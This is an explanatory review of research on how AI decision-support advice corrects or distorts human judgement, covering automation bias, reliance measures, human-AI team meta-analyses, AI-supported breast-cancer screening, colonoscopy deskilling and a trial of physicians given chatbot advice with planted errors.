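# How AI advice affects the accuracy of perception and judgement in high-stakes decisions

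## What it means for AI advice to correct or distort a judgement

In AI-assisted decision-making, software gives a person information, a prediction or a recommendation, and the person makes the decision. Researchers call the software a decision-support system. Radiologists use such systems to look for tumours on scans, air-defence crews use them to identify aircraft, and judges use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. More recently, people in these and other jobs have begun to consult large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, which are trained on text and answer in ordinary language.

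Experiments on such advice date back to at least the early 1990s, when psychologists put pilots in a simulator with an automated checklist that gave a wrong instruction. Researchers have since run hundreds of experiments, on subjects ranging from mammograms to hotel reviews. Most compare the accuracy of people who have the advice with that of people who don't. Fewer compare people who have the advice with the software alone, and that comparison often gives a different result.

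### Perception and judgement

Suppose a radar operator on a warship sees an unidentified aircraft flying towards the ship. She has to work out whether it is an airliner or an attacker, and decide whether to fire, send a warning or wait. Perception here means any belief she has about the situation, including what the aircraft is, and not only what she sees. Her conclusion or choice is the judgement. Perceptual accuracy is how closely her beliefs match the facts.

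A change in perception need not change the judgement. Suppose an operator regards shooting down an airliner as nine times as bad as failing to fire on an attacker. She should then fire only if she is more than 90% sure that the aircraft is hostile, because at 90% a one-in-ten chance of the worse error balances a nine-in-ten chance of the lesser one. If the aircraft is hostile and a decision-support system moves her from 50% to 80%, her perception becomes much more accurate, but she still holds fire. If the system moves her from 88% to 92%, her perception barely changes, but she now fires. Researchers therefore need to test case by case whether perceptual accuracy is a mediator, a variable through which advice affects the decision.

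Ziyang Guo and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, similarly distinguish two things a person needs to do when taking advice, which are to judge correctly how likely the AI is to be right and to choose well given that belief. A doctor who rejects a correct warning may have underrated the software, or she may have rated it properly but had strong evidence of her own that happened to mislead her. An experimenter who records only the rejection cannot tell which happened, although the remedies would be quite different.

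Beliefs also come with a degree of confidence. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. For example, a well-calibrated operator who says she is "80% sure" about each of a hundred aircraft is right about roughly eighty of them. Advice that makes a person more confident but no more accurate can worsen her calibration.

### The four outcomes of advice

Advice is right or wrong, and the person follows or rejects it. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an aircraft is hostile, this gives four outcomes.

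| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right answer | Wrong answer |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong answer | Right answer |

Two rates summarise the table. The adherence rate is the share of right advice that the person follows. The correct-override rate is the share of wrong advice that the person replaces with the right answer. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong, so a person who managed it perfectly would score 100% on both. (With more than two possible answers, someone can reject wrong advice and still be wrong, and the table needs another cell.)

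The table does not show whether the advice made any difference. An operator who had already recognised the airliner "follows" the system's correct label without needing it. Advice corrects a judgement when it turns what would have been a wrong judgement into a right one, and distorts it when it turns what would have been a right judgement into a wrong one.

### Following too readily and rejecting too readily

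Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing something because the machine gave no alert. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, trace the idea to the cockpit studies of the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. In one of these, a 1992 simulator study, an engine caught fire, and pilots using an automated checklist received an instruction to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three quarters of them did so, against the evidence of their instruments. Only a quarter of the pilots using a traditional checklist shut down the wrong engine.

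A person makes an error of commission when they act on a wrong cue. An error of omission is a failure to act because no cue came, as when a pilot flying on autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude because no alarm sounds, even though the altimeter plainly disagrees with the flight plan.

Jovchevski and colleagues count either error as automation bias only if evidence against the machine was available. A pilot who follows a wrong instruction with nothing to contradict it is unlucky rather than biased. They also separate a weak form, in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which the person sees it and defers to the machine anyway. Making the contrary evidence more prominent may help a pilot who did not look, but it will do less for one who looked and trusted the checklist more. The research they review links stronger bias to systems that recommend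 a specific action than to systems that only support the person's analysis. Advice aimed directly at the judgement therefore carries more of this risk than advice aimed at the perception.

Algorithm aversion, the opposite of over-reliance, means rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been more accurate. In the best-known experiments, people rejected an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance on AI was more common than over-reliance, though this varied considerably by context.

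Whether people wrongly reject AI advice or wrongly follow it depends partly on how expert they are, or think they are. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier research in which experts tended to discount even superior advice and novices tended to follow even poor advice. In their experiment, people made a series of personal-finance decisions with an AI adviser. Those who rated their financial expertise highly accepted less and less of the advice as the session went on, although all of it was sound. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own view.

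### When a person with advice beats the AI alone

For yes-or-no questions the two rates fix the accuracy of the person and the AI together. If *p* is the share of cases on which the AI is right, then

team accuracy = *p* × adherence rate + (1 − *p*) × correct-override rate.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a person corrects 40% of its errors. If she follows 95% of its right advice, the team is right 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 84% of the time, which is better than the AI alone. If she follows only 85% of its right advice, the team is right 0.68 + 0.08 = 76% of the time, which is worse. She corrects the same share of errors in both cases, but rejects more right advice in the second. The team matches the AI alone when she follows 90% of its right advice.

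A person can also gain accuracy without being able to tell good advice from bad. Suppose someone choosing between two options follows a random share *a* of the advice from an AI that is right with probability *p*. He follows *a* of the right advice and overrides 1 − *a* of the wrong advice, so his expected accuracy is *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *a*), or (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1) × *a*. With an 80% accurate AI, that is 0.20 + 0.60*a*. He scores 50% if he follows half the advice and 74% if he follows 90% of it. Each extra ten points of blind agreement adds six points of accuracy, up to the AI's own 80%. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) proves that whenever the AI is better than chance, blind agreement raises expected accuracy but can never lift it above the AI's.

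Two explanations of AI advice can improve accuracy equally while affecting people's use of the advice differently. In one hypothetical example, an AI is right 70% of the time, and people follow half its advice at random, which gives them 50% accuracy. One explanation leads them to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another leads them to follow 90%, but the 10% they reject is all correct advice. Accuracy rises to 60% in both cases, so comparing accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

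Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, observed something close to blind agreement in real people. They asked 240 people, none of them car dealers or appraisers, whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The researchers chose the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 75%. One group saw only the AI's verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical specifications, each with a written explanation. The fuller display went with higher accuracy, 66.9% against 61.8%, and the two rates account for the gain:

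| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence rate | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Correct-override rate | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Team accuracy | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The separate verdicts made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong, though the statistical evidence is stronger for the increase when it was right. Both groups would have been more accurate, at 75%, if they had accepted every verdict. The effect came from listings on which the photographs and the specifications supported the same verdict. People took this agreement as confirmation, even though the researchers had arranged for the AI to be no more accurate on those listings than on the others.

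The source of a gain in accuracy matters for future decisions, though not for the cars already judged. A gain from blind agreement lasts only as long as the AI stays more accurate than the person, and it disappears if the software is given cases unlike those it learned from. Blind agreement also undermines the usual reason for keeping a person in charge, which is that she will catch the machine's mistakes.

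As the AI's accuracy, *p*, rises, overriding its advice becomes riskier. A randomly chosen override is right one time in five when the AI is 80% accurate and one time in twenty when it is 95% accurate. A person can also reject less of the AI's right advice before the team becomes less accurate than the AI alone. If she catches 40% of the AI's errors, she can reject up to 10% of its right advice at *p* = 0.80, about 4% at 0.90 and about 2% at 0.95.

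There are two reasons not to conclude that people should stop overriding very accurate systems. First, the formula treats all errors as equal, but in air defence or cancer screening one correct override may be worth many needless ones. Second, the two rates change with *p*. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly accurate systems and too little on weaker ones, so users may be less watchful when the AI is more accurate.

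### How experiments measure reliance

To tell whether advice corrected or distorted a judgement, an experimenter has to know what the person thought beforehand. In the usual design, the participant therefore answers, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this design from research on human advisers and based two measures on it. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people kept their answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong.

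Suppose a doctor reads 100 scans with an AI system that is right on 80 of them. On her own, she gets 60 of those 80 right and 10 of the 20 the system gets wrong, for a total of 70. After seeing the advice, she switches to the system's answer on 10 of the 20 scans where only the system was right, and on 4 of the 10 where only she was right. The advice has corrected 10 judgements and distorted 4, so her total rises from 70 to 76.

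Her adherence rate is 88% (70 out of 80), but her relative AI reliance is only 50%, because on most of those 70 scans she had the right answer before the advice came. When the advice was wrong, her correct-override rate was 30% and her relative self-reliance was 60%. Schemmer and colleagues leave out all cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, arguing that nobody can observe reliance there. That is reasonable as measurement, but when the doctor and the system make the same mistake, the advice may well strengthen her wrong belief, and the two relative measures do not capture this.

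Researchers have not settled on one way to measure appropriate reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, ten compared final answers with the advice, ten used the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a scheme that classifies the technology's influence as beneficial or harmful. The shared mistake just described counts as over-reliance in the simplest scheme, but Schemmer's measures don't count it at all. Many of the experiments also measured how much people said they trusted the AI, but trust is an attitude rather than a behaviour, and people can follow a system they distrust.

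Twenty of the 22 experiments included the answer-advice-answer design, which has weaknesses. People who have committed to an answer may anchor on it and move less than they otherwise would. Many real workplaces also skip the first answer, because the software's output is on the screen when the person first looks at the case. For both reasons, Schoeffer and colleagues study the simultaneous arrangement, but they cannot see what the person would have said alone. A design that gives advice on every case is also unlikely to detect errors of omission, which depend on the machine giving no advice. Finally, 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, which is a poor basis for predictions about radiologists or officers.

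*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 74 papers on people working with AI. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice, and were never told whether they had been right. They therefore had almost no chance to learn when to trust the AI.

### The average result

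*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the main attempt to average this research, combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in those 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

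The relevant comparison depends on the setting. When law or ethics requires a human decision, the realistic alternative to a person with AI advice is a person without it, and the advice helped on average. When the AI could decide by itself, adding a person tended to reduce accuracy.

The loss was concentrated in tasks where people chose among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). Diagnosis, target identification and bail decisions are all tasks of this kind. Tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain (*g* = 0.19). With only 34 effect sizes, that gain is not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

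It also mattered whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the person was better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the collection kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy of 73% the same across tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with advice, still below the AI's 73%. On images of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to override the AI. The formula makes that plausible, but they did not test it.

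Berger and colleagues think the average understates how well people and AI can perform together. In the minority of experiments where participants learned the right answers, the combination did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12), compared with −0.17 in the rest. The difference was larger when the AI also explained itself, with 0.30 for experiments with feedback and −0.31 for those without. The intervals are wide and no experiment in the collection deliberately varied feedback, so the evidence that it helps is promising but tentative. Wolczynski and colleagues also point out that doctors often never learn whether a diagnosis was right, and financial advisers may wait years to find out, so experiments without feedback may be closer to real working conditions than their critics suggest.

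In an October 2026 update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to search the literature, select papers and extract the numbers. They restricted the search to generative AI, the family that includes LLMs. The collection of 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers is almost entirely new, but it shows the same pattern as before. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). More capable AI has not, on average, made the combination better than its stronger member.

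The second figure is less reliable than the size of the collection suggests. Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the loss shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. People checked the agents' work on 30 papers at each stage. The 2024 average is a better guide to cancer-detection software and court risk scores, which are mostly not generative AI. Neither average predicts well what will happen in a particular hospital or command post, because more than 90% of the variation in each collection comes from real differences between experiments rather than chance.

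## Breast-cancer screening: AI that helps radiologists see more

Breast-cancer screening programmes offer women without symptoms regular mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. A radiologist examines the images and either clears the woman or recalls her for further tests. Detecting signs of cancer on the scan is a matter of perception, and deciding whether to recall her is a matter of judgement. The decision follows closely from what the radiologist sees, so more accurate perception should lead to better decisions. Cancer is rare, at roughly one in 150 women screened, and easy to miss, so European programmes usually have two radiologists read every scan.

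Radiologists have had software to help them for decades. According to Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, American clinics widely adopted an older generation of this software, known as computer-aided detection, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to show the expected benefit. The best evidence that newer AI does better comes from a Swedish randomised trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI).

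### How the Swedish trial used AI

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support. Sixteen radiologists read the scans. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's scans they would read. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, describe the procedure in the AI group:

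1. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Its makers had calibrated it so that about a tenth of scans would receive each score.
2. Scans with scores of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and scans with a score of 10 went to two.
3. The radiologist could see the score from the start. Scans in roughly the riskiest 1% carried an extra flag, and radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.
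4. On scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas and gave each area its own score. These marks stayed hidden at first, and the radiologist turned them on at the end of her reading.
5. The radiologist then cleared the woman, recalled her, or took the case to a meeting at which two radiologists decided together.

People tend to miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, so a high score should make a radiologist search harder, and a low score should make her less likely to raise a false alarm. Hernström and colleagues call this a "beneficial bias". The marks were meant to point out something she might have overlooked.

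The radiologists did not simply follow the software. It gave its top score to 7.2% of the scans, but they recalled only 2.1% of the women in the AI group. Even among women whose scans had the extra flag, they recalled only 38.9%.

### Detection, false alarms and workload

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final results. Together with the earlier figures from Hernström and colleagues, they give this comparison:

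| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Share of known cancers detected at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of women without cancer who avoided recall (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
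| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group found more cancers with hardly any change in the number of false alarms, which would have risen if they had simply recalled more women. Among recalled women, 30.5% had cancer in the AI group, compared with 25.5% in the other group. With AI, the radiologists were better at telling scans with cancer from scans without it, and they needed 44% fewer readings.

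Radiologists using the software detected 29% more cancers in the full trial, compared with 20% more among the first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned when to trust the software, because follow-up tests on recalled women showed them whether it had been right. That would fit Berger and colleagues' finding that results were better in experiments with feedback, but the rise from 20% to 29% could also be due to chance.

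Results from other countries are similar. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, radiologists in a German study of 463,094 women detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, with almost the same recall rate. That study did not assign women at random, so MASAI is stronger evidence. But MASAI had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether radiologists using the AI did better than the AI would have done by itself.

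### Why cancers found between screenings matter

Detecting more cancers does not necessarily help patients. Some tumours grow so slowly that a woman would never have noticed them, and finding one, which doctors call overdiagnosis, exposes her to treatment that has no benefit.

Interval cancers, which screening did not detect and which are found before the next screening or within two years of the last one, help show whether the extra detections matter. If AI helps radiologists find tumours that would soon have caused symptoms, there should be fewer interval cancers afterwards. The number of interval cancers also reflects a possible harm of AI, since a low score might reassure a radiologist into clearing a woman who has cancer.

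The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval 35% lower to 18% higher). Gommers and colleagues had set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did so. Radiologists with AI therefore did little or no worse on this measure with far less work, but the trial did not show that they did better.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but their group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, so about 65 extra cancers in the AI group remain to be explained. Some may be tumours that would have surfaced after the follow-up ended, in which case AI brought the diagnosis forward by years. Others may be overdiagnosis,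 and some of the difference may be chance.

The same doubt applies to the rise in sensitivity, because the calculation includes only cancers that were eventually found. Even if AI had prevented no interval cancers, the 76 extra detections would have raised sensitivity from 73.8% to about 78%.

The types of cancer found are more reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. Most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. AI did not increase detection of the lowest-grade non-invasive tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 versus 89) or larger than two centimetres (38 versus 48). This pattern suggests that AI led to earlier diagnosis of some important cancers, although Gommers and colleagues present the interval-cancer comparisons only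 as descriptive.

### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong suggestions. In the study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that guides what doctors do next. Each mammogram came with a category that an AI system had supposedly suggested. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

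| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. But when the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced to answer correctly, though they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. By the accuracy formula, the very experienced group would have scored about 71% on the 40 mammograms and the inexperienced about 62%, compared with 70% for the suggestions alone.

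The experiment is a limited guide to missed cancers. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the figures do not show how the radiologists would have done alone, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. Choosing the exact category is also a stricter test than deciding whether to recall a woman, because a radiologist can pick the wrong category and still send her for the right tests.

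Later experiments found the same weakness, though the size of the effect varied. In *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI output. They showed automation bias in 36.1% of those cases, and in about 17% when a heat map marked the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. But heat maps are not a dependable safeguard. The display in the Dratsch experiment also included one, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

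*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested how readers responded to real mistakes made by a commercial AI system. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. Eye tracking also recorded slightly fewer fixations per second on these scans with AI (0.44) than without it (0.47). The readers appear to have searched a little less thoroughly when the AI marked nothing, which makes many of these misses errors of omission.

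Surprisingly, the readers' specificity rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it on healthy women's scans that the system had wrongly marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such scan, on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone and two did with AI. The AI had given its marks scores of only 35% and 10%, and low scores like these may have reassured the readers.

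Another possible explanation is that the readers had become more reluctant to recall women by the second round, when they all used AI. That would have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms. The eye-tracking data make it less likely that this fully explains the results, but the differences in gaze were small. The study would have been more convincing if half of the readers had started with AI.

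### How both results can hold

MASAI measured the overall effect of AI on ordinary screening, while the laboratory studies concentrated on cases where the AI was wrong. The overall effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. In the Taib test set, the AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers, or 35%. A 32-percentage-point fall in sensitivity on those cancers would lower overall sensitivity by about 11 points.

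Real error rates are probably much lower. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested the software on a large set of past scans. The version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected at screening. If radiologists' sensitivity fell by 32 percentage points on the other 13%, their overall sensitivity would fall by about 4 points. A gain of 5 points on the 87% would more than offset this loss. The same version gave its top score to 45.0% of the interval cancers, which screening had missed, so there was room for such a gain.

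The rarity of cancer also changes what a radiologist can infer from the AI's output. In the Taib test set, 14 of the 20 cases the AI had cleared were cancers. In a population like MASAI's, the published error rates imply that fewer than two in every 1,000 scans below the top score would contain a cancer. A radiologist who relaxes when the score is low will therefore nearly always be right, but the few women she wrongly clears may be seriously harmed.

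The rarity of cancer also affects how well radiologists read scans without AI. The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), estimates that about 0.4% of women in a North American screening population have cancer, and warns that people are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. Readers are probably more alert in laboratory tests where half or more of the scans show cancer than they would be at work, so these tests may understate how much help radiologists need in ordinary screening.

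The workflow in MASAI also gave some protection. The radiologists examined the images before they saw the marks, and two of them read each scan with the top score. The software rated risk, but the radiologist decided whether to recall the patient. In the Dratsch experiment, by contrast, the system suggested the answer the radiologist had to give. Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before opening the AI's output. MASAI followed that advice for the marks but not for the score. No one has tested how much of its success came from the order of the steps.

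Planted errors can also differ from natural ones, because a researcher can attach a wrong suggestion to a scan that any radiologist would normally read correctly. A real system is more likely to fail on subtle cancers that a person might miss anyway. Planted errors are therefore useful for measuring how far people defer to AI, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many patients that deference would harm. The Taib results show that natural errors can also do harm, since readers working alone had found most of the cancers the AI missed.

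### Whether unaided skill declines

A radiologist or endoscopist who uses AI every day might become worse at working without it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

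Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. After the centres introduced AI in late 2021, it was on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before its arrival with those in the three months after:

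| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) after AI arrived. Doctors then found more with AI on than off, but did no better with it than they had done before it came. Looking only at the months after its arrival would therefore suggest that AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI in this way, because the doctors in the comparison group also use it at other times.

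That suspicion could apply to MASAI, whose radiologists moved between the two groups. If working with AI made them less alert without it, they would have found fewer cancers in the comparison group than ordinary double reading does. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI. This is somewhat reassuring because the comparison was with the period before AI, although other things may also have changed.

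Critics of the Polish study doubt that AI caused the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, pointed out that the doctors may have been rushed or tired because the number of examinations nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from waiting lists and may also have changed the mix of patients. The decline persisted after adjustment for age and sex, but the number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

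van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, propose that doctors redirected their attention instead of losing skill. A doctor who expects the AI to spot growths may concentrate on exposing every part of the bowel. That would be a sensible division of labour if it improved results with AI on, but in these centres the results with AI were no better than before. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues said that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter.

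A longer study in Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with AI in half of the examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the centre introduced AI maintained a higher detection rate in the rooms without it, and the weaker doctors showed no significant change. However, the matching may have missed some differences between the patients in the two kinds of room. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura and colleagues acknowledge that the group without AI had more invasive cancers, 1.8% against 0.7%, and attribute this mainly to such differences.

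There is less evidence for mammography. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers found fewer cancers when they expected computer support, but the readers may have made less effort rather than lost skill permanently. A doctor who has only relaxed can recover quickly when the software fails, while one who has lost the skill needs retraining. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule regular work with the AI switched off and record performance with and without it separately. This would also help show whether doctors are losing skill or just making less effort.

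## Diagnosis with a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Mammography software scores an image and marks parts of it, whereas a chatbot can read a written account of almost any patient and reply with a likely diagnosis, the evidence for it and the next test to order. It usually writes confidently and gives no score to show how likely it is to be right.

### A trial with planted errors

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, describe a randomised trial they ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT-4o. Half of the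 physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers added errors to the recommendations for three of the six cases.

The trial's advance registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), describes the scoring. For each case, the physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

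| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 22 | 22 |
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis score | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) and the first-choice score by 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6). According to the registry copy on MedPath, a reasonable alternative earned half marks, so the first-choice score is not quite the share of correct diagnoses.

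These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on each flawed case was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% lost nothing, the physicians who did consult it lost about 40 points per flawed case. Scores also varied more in the group with errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as one would expect if some cases went badly wrong and others were unaffected.

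The researchers chose an error rate of one case in two, much higher than a doctor would normally meet. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of 31 LLMs on medical consultations with no planted errors, found that the worst performers gave seriously harmful advice in up to 22.2% of cases. If a chatbot were wrong in one case in ten, and each error led to a loss of 28 points, the average loss would be 2.8 points.

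The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it shows that flawed advice is worse than sound advice, but not whether it is worse than none. An earlier trial by the same team suggests it may not be. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, physicians scored 42.6% with conventional resources and 71.4% when they could also use an LLM. Physicians in the later trial scored 73.3% with errors in half their advice, far above 42.6%. The comparison is rough, because the cases, the graders or the physicians probably differed between trials. Trained physicians with unaltered LLM advice scored 71.4% in the earlier trial and 84.9% in the later one.

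### Whether people defer to machines in particular

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to calling this result automation bias. They argue that wrong information from any source lowers diagnostic accuracy, so the trial does not isolate a bias specific to machines. A physician who heard the same wrong diagnosis from a senior colleague might have done just as badly. The trial is open to this objection because its registration treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, and that gap would exist even if physicians deferred to software no more than to other sources.

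An extra control group could test whether wrong advice lowers physicians' scores more when they think it comes from ChatGPT. Its members would read the same wrong suggestions, word for word, but believe that they came from an experienced colleague. If their scores fell less than those of the ChatGPT group, the difference would be due to the belief that the advice came from a machine. A further group with no advice would show how much the wrong suggestions lowered scores.

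In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with diagnostic advice. The advice was accurate for six X-rays and inaccurate for two. Human experts wrote all of it, but half of the participants read that it came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. Whether the advice was labelled as coming from an AI made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got the diagnosis wrong every time they received inaccurate advice. The radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but they still followed it.

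This supports Zwaan and colleagues, though it does not prove their point for chatbots. A later experiment with the same materials, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave only correct advice and found higher accuracy when the advice was labelled as AI, so the label can sometimes matter. Short notes on an X-ray also differ from a page of fluent argument from an LLM. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that such fluency makes people more likely to defer, but found no study that tested this directly.

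Part of the disagreement is about what the term means. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, an error counts if evidence against the machine was available, even if the person would have accepted the same advice from a colleague. The physicians in Pakistan had the case descriptions, so many of their errors would probably count. The objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because if physicians defer to any confident suggestion, teaching them to distrust AI will address only part of the problem.

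### What physicians gain from unaltered advice

Early results were disappointing when physicians used an LLM whose advice had not been altered. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work with or without GPT-4 in late 2023. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases based on real patients. The cases had never been public, so the model could not have learned them in training.

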